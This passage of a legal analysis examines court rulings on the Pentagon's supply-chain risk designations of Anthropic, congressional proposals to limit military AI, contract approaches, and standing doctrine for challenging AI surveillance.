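Much of her evidence was about timing. Michael finished his four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, one business day after Hegseth's post, and Hegseth signed the determination the next day. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed an agency to reach the conclusion its leader had preferred from the start. But that agency had spent six weeks reconsidering a question it had already studied. Here, every document supporting the designation dated from March 2 or 3 or from the litigation, except a contractor's background report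 of February 26, which contained no evidence of the alleged risks. The Department's rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, and said that reorganizations had moved the job to his office.

The government's reasons also changed. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it cannot access a model once the Department has deployed it. A week later, Michael's second declaration dropped the claim and discussed only the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes. By the summer, the government's lawyers told the court that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern". Lin said at the July hearing that the record had "gotten worse for the government", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says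 Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Officials' behavior also fit poorly with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a step that would have treated Claude as essential to national defense. The day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei his "very close" email. In April, Anthropic briefed agencies on its new Mythos model, which it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports in the court file, the National Security Agency, part of the Department, was starting to deploy the model.

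These facts are not equally strong. An agency might accept a risk in a tool for finding software flaws that it would not accept in a weapon, and talks in April are indirect evidence of what Hegseth believed in March. Lin cited them on the constitutional claims, where she could look beyond the administrative record, but left them out of her pretext analysis. The email is much harder to explain away, because two days earlier its author had called Anthropic a "hostile" party whose software might contain backdoors.

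But the email does not show that the Department acted because of speech. A buyer using a threat to win a contract term would also keep bargaining after carrying out the threat, hoping the supplier would now give in. The email is good evidence that the Department did not really fear sabotage, but weaker evidence that it was punishing criticism. Lin drew both conclusions, but the D.C. Circuit's majority rejected the second.

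### The refused contract term

The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found no causal link between it and the Section 4713 designation. Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the Department acted on Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term" the Department considered essential, not on the company's support for more regulation of AI. All three judges, including Karen Henderson, who later dissented, had already described that refusal as the "impetus" for the designation when they declined to suspend it on April 8, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

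Katsas had good evidence for this. Anthropic had advocated AI regulation for years while the Department kept buying from it. The ultimatum was about a contract term, and the designation followed within days of the company's refusal.

However, the majority and Judge Lin described different speech. Katsas contrasted the refusal with Anthropic's general support for regulation, which was never the most likely cause. Lin focused on the public argument over the two limits. *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (Calvert, 2026) had described Anthropic's claim as one of punishment for "publicly expressing—and sticking to" its views, and the two courts in effect emphasized different halves of that phrase. The halves are hard to separate because Anthropic's public refusal and public criticism came in the same February 26 statement.

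Because the causes were mixed, the burden of proof may matter more than the facts. The government had to prove that the refusal alone would have led to the same result only if the press campaign was a substantial motive; otherwise, Anthropic lost before the government had to prove anything. Michael's memorandum, which the majority also drew on for the Department's reasons, makes it difficult to say that the press campaign contributed nothing. The majority's finding would be easier to accept if it were that the Department would have excluded Anthropic anyway. The narrower designation supports that conclusion fairly well, and a military that insists on all lawful uses has an obvious reason to stop buying from a company that refuses them.

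### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment requires a fair procedure only when the government takes away life, liberty or property, and nobody has a property right in a future government contract. Anthropic instead claimed a loss of liberty under what courts call the "stigma-plus" test, which requires a company to show that the government damaged its reputation and also took away some legal right or status. The classic example is *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief had posted notices in liquor stores naming a woman as an excessive drinker, which shamed her and made it illegal to sell her alcohol.

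Judge Lin found that the government had both stigmatized Anthropic and taken away its right to compete for government work on the same terms as everyone else. The Section 3252 designation labeled the company a potential "adversary" of the United States, and the President had accused it of endangering soldiers. The government cited Anthropic's growing revenue in the spring as evidence that it had suffered no stigma, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had blocked the measures by then.

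The next step was to decide what procedure Anthropic should have had. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about ending a man's disability benefits without a prior hearing, courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much that risk would fall with more procedure, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing that procedure. The test is flexible, and the Court ruled against the benefits recipient.

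Both sides had weighty interests, so the California decision depended mostly on the risk of a mistake. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could interfere with Claude in the middle of an operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it could not, and Lin concluded that the company could have cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had shown it the memorandum. Asking first would have been a small burden on the government. The Department tests each new model before using it and decides when to install it, so it could safely have waited for a written reply. Secrecy was no obstacle either, since the government later filed the whole administrative record publicly. Lin accepted that urgency can justify acting first, as when the government freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it, but she found no comparable urgency here.

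Section 4713, the statute before the D.C. Circuit, requires an agency to notify a supplier and let it respond before deciding, unless an urgent security interest requires immediate action. In that case the agency may "temporarily delay" the notice but must give it as soon as practicable. Anthropic argued that the Department had claimed urgency without justification. The majority held that any mistake was harmless, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The Department sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3. Because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could no longer show that not being heard earlier had harmed it. The majority also rejected the constitutional claim, because it accepted that the Department had to move quickly and could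 hear Anthropic afterward.

The harmless-error holding makes practical sense. Sending the case back in September would have meant another hearing on the same materials before the same Secretary, who had already given his answer. But the reasoning makes it easy for an agency to skip the advance notice that Congress required, as long as it later invites a response and rejects it. Advance notice matters because officials change their minds more easily before they have committed themselves, and Hegseth had publicly called this decision "final" in February. When Lin considered the Department's failure to follow Section 3252's procedures, she reasoned that Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information, despite his commitment to the designation. She took the point from the D.C. Circuit's own *Hesai* ruling nine days earlier, in which the court declined to presume that an earlier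 chance to respond would have made no difference.

The urgency finding is more doubtful. The Department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and allowing Anthropic a week or two to answer a four-page memorandum would not have changed that schedule. A ban on new purchases may have been more urgent, but the Department could have declined to buy anything from Anthropic while it waited for the answer.

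### How far the rulings conflict

Both courts can be right about what the two statutes mean, as Katsas acknowledged, because Section 3252 concerns what an "adversary" may do and Section 4713 covers "any person". The due process rulings also rest partly on different facts. Judge Lin reviewed two social media posts that offered no procedure, along with a designation under a law that does not provide for advance notice to the company. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a single designation, after the company had seen the evidence and received an answer. The courts still disagree about how much proof of urgency the Constitution requires. Lin took her standard, a "showing of particularized need", largely from earlier D.C. Circuit decisions, so on this point the majority seems to be at odds with its own court's precedents as much as with her ruling.

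The retaliation rulings are the hardest to reconcile. Both courts accepted that the First Amendment forbids punishing a supplier for its speech. Hegseth signed two letters about the same company on the same date, with nearly identical explanations, and it is difficult to believe that he was retaliating in one and not in the other. It would be sensible to treat the orders against civilian agencies and private business as punishment and the exclusion from the Department's own systems as a buyer's decision, but neither court did so. Lin held that the Section 3252 designation was retaliatory, even though it too concerned only defense systems.

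Part of the explanation is that Lin was also reviewing the President's post and the commercial ban, and treated all the measures as one campaign, which the government's lawyers conceded was the right way to view them. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a smaller decision, which is easier to explain without bad motives. Neither ruling binds the other court. The Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal of Lin's March injunction, at both sides' request, to wait for the D.C. Circuit, so when the September decision came, no other appeals court had ruled on whether the Department was punishing speech.

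## The case for settling these questions outside court

If the full D.C. Circuit rehears the case and Anthropic wins, the Department would lose the Section 4713 designation. Whether it wins or loses, the Department could still buy another company's model under a contract that permits all lawful uses. Neither outcome would settle whether soldiers may let an AI model pick targets, or how far the military may use one to study Americans' data, because neither side asked the courts to decide those questions.

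Some scholars and policy analysts conclude that the answer has to come from outside the courts, usually from Congress. *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the main statement of this view, appeared a week before Hegseth's deadline. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who once worked on national security law at the Justice Department, objected less to either side's position than to a defense secretary and a chief executive settling the matter between themselves. He thinks a company may sell on its own terms and the government may buy from someone else, but he would not want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions.

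He asks readers to judge any rule by how it would work under a different president. A new administration in 2029 might want to drop xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for refusing to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Someone who wants courts to protect Anthropic's place in government should be ready to see them protect xAI's. He adds that Anthropic's limits apply only to its own product, so the government can escape them by changing suppliers, while a statute would bind it whichever model it bought.

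Rozenshtein nonetheless doubted that the designation would be legal, and on March 13 he filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket. A court can stop an agency from misusing a procurement law and still be a poor place to write rules for military AI. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, also wanted Congress to step in. According to ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), he warned that threatening a designation would take the dispute beyond contract negotiation.

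The *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), filed by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked the D.C. Circuit to check only whether the Department had made the findings and followed the steps that Congress required, and to leave the Department's power to exclude suppliers intact. The brief therefore supports having courts enforce the statute rather than settling the dispute elsewhere.

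The Department also invoked Congress's authority. Emil Michael, who negotiated for it, called Anthropic's position undemocratic and said no company would dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", Lawfare reported. For Michael, whatever Congress has not forbidden is allowed. But Rozenshtein, like Anthropic, thinks the surveillance laws predate what AI can do, so "lawful" now covers more than it once did. In his view, the executive wins by default until Congress acts.

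### What the Senate committee wrote

Congress could have changed the dispute by changing which uses are lawful. If it had banned mass surveillance of Americans by AI, Anthropic could have accepted the Department's "all lawful uses" clause on that point without giving anything up.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put limits of this kind into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the text largely follows a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons that the Republican majority accepted. Commanders would have to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, step in and shut it down, and the Department would have to keep records of how the system chose its targets. A central repository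 would collect failures and near misses. AI could take no part in the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It could still help with nuclear targeting, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid that too.

The draft would also ban using this technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). That sounds close to Anthropic's limit on surveillance, but Liang finds the protection less specific than the protections in other Democratic bills.

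On weapons, the committee mostly sided with the Department. Its draft endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology. But it also addresses Anthropic's concern about reliability, by making the Department's operational testing office check that each system works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Amodei's statement that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Testing would be a better answer to a worry about reliability than a permanent ban if the office can do the work, but the Department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

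The draft's central and vaguest requirement is that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the Department's policy on autonomous weapons, which has never clearly defined it. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court gave "appropriate" as an example of a word Congress uses to leave an agency flexibility, so a judge would probably let the Department decide how much human judgment is appropriate.

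Other senators tried to be more exact. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would cover AI that only recommends targets, and would require rules within 90 days setting out a clear chain of command for each system, according to the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026). The text of another bill, S. 4697, published by the U.S. Congress, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement. The Department's directive covers weapons that can select *and* engage targets. Because the bill uses "or", it would on its face also cover a system that finds targets but leaves the shooting to a person, as many systems already do.

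The House version would leave more to the Department, which would write the new rules itself and could presumably loosen them later. The bill would require the Department to revise Directive 3000.09 and extend it to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, an analyst at the Hudson Institute called this a "big change." President Trump had already ordered the Department on June 5 to rewrite the directive.

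### Where the bill stands

The AI provisions have stalled because of disputes that have little to do with AI. On July 14, the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debating its bill, but fell short of the 60 votes needed because Democrats refused to treat a defense bill as routine during the war with Iran, Legis1 reported. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. According to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026), House leaders also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules, though Senate Republican leaders say they lack the votes to pass it. President Trump has said he will sign nothing else until the act reaches him.

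By September 1 the Senate had not yet begun debate. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put strong limits in the bill. In early December lawmakers were weighing other additions to it, The Washington Sun reported.

Congress has passed a defense authorization every year for more than six decades, so some version will probably become law. The Senate's AI limits are much less certain to be in it, since the two chambers must agree on one text and the House preferred to leave the details to the Department. A House committee has already voted down an amendment that responded directly to the Anthropic dispute. Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* quotes one speaker as saying, "We haven't even figured out what to do on artificial intelligence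 as a body."

This record is good evidence that Congress may not act, but it doesn't show that Congress can't write rules for military AI. A committee with a Republican majority agreed on detailed rules within four months of the ultimatum. So far the difficulty has been getting them to a vote.

### Approval before deployment

Under one proposal, deadlock in Congress would hinder the executive instead of helping it. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, doubts that legislators can foresee every choice that goes into a government AI system. He would have them name a few dangerous areas, such as criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home, and ban advanced AI there by default. Agencies could still build and test systems, but to deploy one, the president would have to send Congress a description of the model,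 its safeguards, its permitted users and its test results. Congress could add conditions or an expiry date, then pass an ordinary law approving that one system.

His reason is that human staff restrain a president. Soldiers and civil servants must obey the law and can go to prison for breaking it, so they sometimes refuse orders. A model built to obey would have neither reason to refuse. If a few systems come to do the work of whole departments, he argues, choosing them matters as much as choosing a cabinet secretary, whom the Senate must confirm.

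O'Keefe accepts that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, but argues that automating the executive without closer oversight would be worse. He proposes a new congressional office with its own AI experts, some working for each party. His argument that gridlock is the lesser harm is fairly persuasive for domestic policing, where abuse is hard to undo. It would be harder to make for a war, where waiting for a vote could lead to deaths, and his examples do not include weapons abroad. The ban would also need the signature of the president whose powers it limits, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

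Committee oversight requires less of Congress, because many of the tools already exist. The defense authorization law for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard way of assessing the AI models the Department uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Section 1061 of that law gives Congress more information about autonomous weapons, including the Department's legal analysis, as Lawfare explained. Committees can use this information to question officials, in secret if necessary, and to cut funding. They can also consider whether a lawful policy is wise, which judges generally can't. But a committee cannot cancel a designation, and members of the president's party may not want to embarrass him.

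### Changing the designation laws

Congress could also amend the two statutes the Department used against Anthropic. A few added sentences would settle several points the judges argued over, but no 2026 bill appears to amend either statute.

Congress could start with what counts as a supply-chain risk. The Foundation for American Innovation pointed out that Section 4713 already stops agencies from treating foreign ownership alone as proof of a risk. Congress could add the same protection for usage limits that a supplier states openly in its contract. That would override the D.C. Circuit majority's reading in later cases.

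Procedure would be easier to fix. Section 4713 normally requires 30 days' notice, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Congress could cap how long an agency may delay that notice for urgency, and provide that a hearing afterward does not excuse skipping one beforehand. It could also require the written determination to name each narrower measure the agency rejected, so that a court would have a record to examine.

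The Department might ask for an amendment of its own, allowing it to exclude any supplier that will not permit every lawful use. This would at least be candid, since the company would lose the work over its terms without being called a security danger. But no amendment could authorize officials to punish a company for its speech, so Judge Lin's First Amendment ruling would still matter. None of these changes would set rules for how the military may use AI.

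### Contract terms

Until Congress acts, contracts are the main place to set limits on military AI. A company and an agency can agree on a clause in weeks, adjust it to a particular model, and revise it when the model improves. They can also agree in advance on how either side may end the contract, which might have prevented much of the 2026 dispute.

But an agreement's wording has to keep its meaning when the rules behind it change. On a Lawfare podcast in March, Rozenshtein suggested that OpenAI might believe existing law and Department guidelines protected its agreement with the Department against misuse in autonomous weapons, while the Department could be content with the same words because "we can change the guidelines". The President's June order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 showed that this was a realistic worry. If the Department agrees, a company can guard against it by tying the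 clause to the rules in force on the day of signing.

The government may not agree to limits on how it uses a model, since Hegseth's January memorandum makes every such limit an exception to policy. It can also end a contract for its own convenience under ordinary procurement rules, and a contractor with a complaint usually has to keep working during the dispute. A company that cannot see how the Department uses its model, as Anthropic could not, will seldom learn of a breach.

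Bargaining power depends partly on the courts. The trade groups in TechNet's brief argued that technology companies will reconsider whether selling to the government is worth the risk if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a supply-chain designation. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, every supplier will negotiate knowing that a refusal may lead to a designation, whereas if the full court reverses it, a supplier should expect at worst to lose the contract.

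### Who would enforce a statute

Even a good law would send some disputes back to judges, as Section 4713 did. The alternative is to trust the executive to enforce limits on itself. O'Keefe would back his ban with civil and criminal penalties for officials and vendors who willfully break it. He models these on the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money Congress has not provided. But federal prosecutors, who answer to the president, would have to bring the criminal cases, and they are not known to have prosecuted anyone under that act in more than a century. People watched by a secret surveillance program also seldom learn enough to sue.

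How much a statute helps a judge depends on its wording. The Senate draft's ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon would leave a judge little room to defer, because the Department either gave a machine that decision or did not. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would leave about as much room as the D.C. Circuit majority found in "reasonably available".

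## Who can get into court: jurisdiction, standing and redressability

A judge cannot enforce a limit on military AI until someone sues, and federal courts turn many people away. Article III of the Constitution limits them to deciding "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court reads these words to exclude suits by people whose only complaint is that the government is breaking the law.

To have standing to sue, a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury of her own or face one that is imminent, the defendant's conduct must have caused it, and a ruling in her favor must be likely to relieve it. Lawyers call the last requirement redressability. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the leading case, conservationists objected to American funding of projects abroad that threatened endangered animals. Two of them had visited the animals' habitats but had no definite plans to go back,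 and the Supreme Court held that hoping to return "some day" did not establish an imminent injury.

A plaintiff needs a court with jurisdiction as well as standing. Congress decides which courts may hear which claims, so even a plaintiff with an obvious injury may have no court that can hear the claim.

### The developer and its customers

A company that the government has excluded by name has the easiest case for standing. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its main filing in the D.C. Circuit, listed as injuries the canceled agreement with the Department, the damage to its reputation, the loss of a chance to respond, and violations of its constitutional rights. Any one of these would probably be enough. The D.C. Circuit has said that a single dollar of economic harm counts as an injury.

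Anthropic also didn't have to show that the Department would have bought anything from it. In a 1993 case about a Jacksonville program that reserved some city contracts for minority-owned businesses, the Supreme Court held that contractors excluded from the bidding were injured because they could not compete on equal terms, and that they did not need to prove they would have won a contract. A developer can therefore concede, as Anthropic does, that the Department may choose its suppliers, and still sue over a rule that stops it from competing.

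Developers that nobody has formally excluded have a harder time getting into court. A supplier usually challenges a federal purchase in court by filing a bid protest with the US Court of Federal Claims. Percipient.ai, which sells computer vision software, filed one over a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency program called SAFFIRE. It had not bid for the whole contract, but it argued that the agency had ignored a law favoring commercial products. A panel of the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, voted two to one in 2024 to let the suit proceed, according to Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Declines Review in Percipient.ai*. The full court reversed that ruling in August 2025 and refused to widen the class of "interested parties" who may protest, as DLA Piper's *En banc Federal Circuit clarifies “interested party” standing in bid protests* (2025) explains. Many AI developers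 reach the military through a partner's platform, as Anthropic did, and under the ruling they cannot protest unless they bid themselves.

A contractor that has to remove Claude from its work for the Department is injured too, since it must pay to replace the model and may do the job less well afterward. But its injury may be smaller than it first seemed, since the Section 3252 designation does not stop contractors from using Claude as a general tool. According to Wiley Rein, the government's lawyers said the Department could still forbid that use, but only under some other power. A contractor that receives such an instruction needs to find out which power the Department is using. If the instruction is an ordinary contract change, the contractor can usually ask for more money but cannot have the change undone.

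If the Department relies on the Section 4713 designation, the contractor may have no court in which to bring an ordinary statutory challenge. The 2018 law lets a party seek review if an agency has notified it of an exclusion, and it bars other review. The Department notifies the excluded supplier, not everyone who uses the supplier's product. No contractor joined either of Anthropic's cases as a party, and a firm that depends on the Department for income has an obvious reason not to.

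### What the D.C. Circuit asked in April

Even Anthropic's petition raised doubts about jurisdiction. On April 8, in the order that refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation, the three judges told both sides to address whether 41 U.S.C. § 1327, the review provision of the 2018 law, covered the petition, and whether the government had directed or taken any specific "covered procurement action" against the company. They also reminded Anthropic that it had to prove standing with evidence showing a "substantial probability", according to the order listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

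The doubt arose because the law works in steps. An agency head first determines in writing that a supplier poses a risk and specifies which kinds of procurement action the agency may take. The agency may then take those actions, such as excluding the supplier from a contract or forbidding prime contractors to use it as a subcontractor. Section 1327 lets a supplier petition the D.C. Circuit over a "covered procurement action".

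Anthropic had petitioned five days after receiving a letter about Hegseth's determination. If the letter only permitted exclusions that the Department had yet to make, the petition came too early. Because the same section bars any other court from reviewing what an agency does under Section 4713, Anthropic would then have had to wait to challenge the designation until an official rejected the company for a particular contract.

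Anthropic answered that the exclusions had already happened. In his letter, Hegseth invoked "all" the actions in the statute, for "all" covered purchases, "effective immediately". The chief information officer then issued a memorandum telling the Department's offices to remove Anthropic from their lists of approved vendors and to write the restrictions into current and future contracts. Anthropic also quoted the government's own March filing, which described the designation as preventing the company from supplying the Department and contractors from using its products on Department work. That description is hard to reconcile with the government's denial in May that any exclusion had occurred.

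The reminder about standing reflects a standard requirement. In most lawsuits a trial judge collects evidence of the plaintiff's injury, but a petition that starts in an appeals court has no trial judge. Since *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2002), the D.C. Circuit has asked petitioners to supply that evidence at the start. Anthropic had little trouble doing so, and the judges wrote in the same April order that it had documented "potentially significant financial losses".

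A different problem came up in June, when Hegseth refused Anthropic's request to reconsider the designation. Under D.C. Circuit precedent, when a company asks an agency to reconsider a decision, the decision becomes non-final for that company. Any petition for court review it has already filed is then premature, and the agency's later refusal to reconsider does not cure it. The court explained in *Wade v. FCC* (1993) that judges would waste their work if the agency changed its mind while they were writing.

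MLex reported that the government still asked the D.C. Circuit to rule on the merits, and that Anthropic agreed the court had jurisdiction but complained that the Department should have told it about the refusal sooner. However, parties cannot give a federal court jurisdiction by agreement, which is most likely why Anthropic filed a second petition, No. 26-1162. A petition against the June refusal would be valid even if the March petition had come too soon. On June 24 the judges consolidated the two cases, with the government's consent, and ordered another round of briefs that lasted until August 3. Judge Henderson would not have ordered the extra briefs, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket.

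The September opinion resolved jurisdiction and standing in Anthropic's favor, though the company lost on the merits. Judge Katsas described Section 1327 as channeling review of these exclusions into the D.C. Circuit, then rejected each of Anthropic's claims, and the court denied both petitions, as Bot Mutiny reported. The Supreme Court held in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) that a federal court may not decide the merits of a case it has no power to hear, so the majority accepted both jurisdiction and standing by ruling on the merits. Other suppliers facing a blanket designation with immediate effect should be able to go to the D.C. Circuit without waiting to lose a particular contract.

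The other statute, Section 3252, can also block review. When officials limit disclosure of a determination, the law bars review "in any Federal court" of actions "under such authority". Lawfare argued that this might protect only the decision to withhold information, leaving the designation open to challenge, and that Anthropic had several other ways around the bar. Judge Lin reviewed the designation on a record that the government had filed publicly. A developer would find it harder to get review if the Department kept its reasons secret and a court read the bar broadly.

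### When two bans do the same harm

Redressability was the most awkward part of the standing test for Anthropic because its two designations overlapped. If two bans keep a company out of the same market, lifting only one may not help the company.

Suppose Anthropic wants to sell the Department a model for an intelligence analysis system and an assistant that helps a personnel office write letters. The intelligence system is a national security system, so both designations keep Claude out of it. The office assistant is ordinary information technology, so only the Section 4713 designation applies. If a court lifts only that designation, Anthropic can compete for the office work but not the intelligence work. Lifting only the Section 3252 designation would let it compete for neither.

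Partial relief is enough for redressability, since the Supreme Court said in *Larson v. Valente* (1982) that a plaintiff need not show that a ruling will relieve "every injury". The D.C. Circuit petition would therefore have been fairly safe from a redressability objection even if the other designation had stayed in force, but the challenge to the Section 3252 designation looked more vulnerable to one.

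The D.C. Circuit had dismissed a claim on this ground in *Kaspersky Lab v. DHS* (2018). In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to find and remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company, fearing that the Russian government could exploit it. That December, Congress passed a law banning the whole federal government from using Kaspersky products from October 2018. Kaspersky sued over both the order and the law.

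Kaspersky argued that the law was a bill of attainder, meaning an act of Congress that punishes a named person without a trial. The judges disagreed, finding that Congress had acted to protect government systems. That ruling also decided Kaspersky's challenge to the department's order. With the law in place, canceling the order would not let Kaspersky sell anything to the government, and agencies were unlikely to buy software they would soon have to remove. Kaspersky said the order had also hurt its reputation, but the law would have continued to cause the same damage.

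The second ban can come from an agency instead of Congress. In *Delta Construction v. EPA* (2015), California businesses complained that the Environmental Protection Agency's emissions rules made vehicles more expensive. The D.C. Circuit held that they lacked standing because the Transportation Department's fuel economy rules would have kept prices up even without the EPA's.

Anthropic's petition avoided the outcome in *Kaspersky* partly because the company was challenging both designations, and no court had upheld either when it filed. Kaspersky had already lost its challenge to the other ban. Anthropic relied on *Duberry v. District of Columbia* (2019), in which the city had refused to certify the past employment of retired corrections officers who wanted to carry concealed weapons under a federal law. The officers would have needed to meet other conditions even with the certificate, but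 the D.C. Circuit let them sue because a ruling would be a "necessary first step" toward full relief.

Second, Judge Lin's March injunction had blocked the Section 3252 designation while the D.C. Circuit case was pending. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* advised contractors in April that the designation under the 2018 law still kept Claude out of covered work for the Department. A win in the D.C. Circuit would have removed the last formal ban.

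Third, courts relax the redressability requirement when an agency has skipped a required procedure. A plaintiff must show only that the missing step had some connection to the result, not that the agency would have decided differently. This helps a company only in establishing standing, since the majority went on to treat the missing hearing as harmless.

The California case had a simpler protection, because Judge Lin was also reviewing the President's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity", and the harms from those did not come from the Section 4713 designation. A ruling on the Section 3252 designation alone would have been easier to attack. Now that the D.C. Circuit has upheld the other designation, the government could try the *Kaspersky* argument when its appeal resumes in the Ninth Circuit. Anthropic could answer that it is still asking the full D.C.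 Circuit to reverse, and that being called a potential "adversary" under one statute is a different injury from being called a risk under another. Anthropic's position seems better, because otherwise an official could prevent review of one unlawful ban by issuing a second and defending them in separate courts.

### Users inside the government

Soldiers and analysts know best how the Department uses AI models, but they are poorly placed to sue. An analyst who loses access to a useful tool has lost something that belongs to her employer. Congress has sent most disputes over an analyst's working conditions to administrative boards instead of the courts.

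An officer who thinks an order to use a model is illegal has a more serious complaint, but may still lack standing. Captain Nathan Smith, an Army intelligence officer stationed in Kuwait, sued in 2016 because he believed that Congress had not authorized the war against the Islamic State and that fighting it broke his oath to defend the Constitution. A federal judge in Washington held that this conflict of conscience did not give him standing. The D.C. Circuit later threw out the appeal as moot because he had left the Army. A service member punished for refusing an order has a real injury, but refusing means risking a court-martial.

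### People who fear AI surveillance

One of Anthropic's two limits was meant to protect Americans from mass surveillance, but they would have trouble suing over such surveillance themselves. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by activists who said that an Army program for monitoring civilian protest had chilled their speech. The Court held, five to four, that the program's mere existence did not injure them.

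*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) made the requirement stricter. A 2008 law let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued the day it took effect. They said they regularly spoke to the kind of people the government would target, and that some of them were already paying to travel abroad instead of using the phone.

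The Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and he found that theirs depended on a chain of guesses. The government would have to target their contacts, choose this law over its other powers, get approval from the surveillance court, succeed in intercepting the messages, and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations among them. Their travel costs did not give them standing either, because plaintiffs cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never happen. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, writing that the interceptions were about as likely as most future events that common sense predicts.

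AI would add links to this chain. A plaintiff would have to show that the Department held data about her, that it ran a model over that data, and that the result harmed her. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) makes the harm difficult to show. A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses had standing. On that reasoning, someone whom a model wrongly flags as a threat might lack standing as long as the flag stays in a file. That result would be harsh when officials use the model to choose whom to look at next.

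Redressability would be a problem too. An order against using Claude for surveillance would not help her if the Department could do the same work with another company's model. She would need to challenge the surveillance itself.

Alito denied that his ruling put the 2008 law beyond review, partly because prosecutors must notify a defendant before using evidence from such surveillance. Government lawyers had given the Court the same assurance. It later emerged that prosecutors had not been notifying defendants whose cases grew out of the program, and they began doing so only in late 2013. Leaks have helped other plaintiffs establish standing. After Edward Snowden leaked a secret order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records, a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, had standing to challenge the call-records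 program.

For now, a developer is a more practical plaintiff than the people its limits protect, because it can show that it lost a contract. But it sues over its own losses, not over what surveillance the law allows. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology could take part in the D.C. Circuit case without showing standing only because they filed as friends of the court, which let them make arguments but not ask for an order (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

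### When the evidence is secret

A plaintiff who has standing can still lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The modern rule comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died when a bomber crashed during a test of secret equipment, and their widows asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court held that the head of the department must claim the privilege personally, and that a judge must decide, if possible without reading the document, whether there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. When the families finally obtained the report about half a century later, it was mostly about poor maintenance and crew errors.

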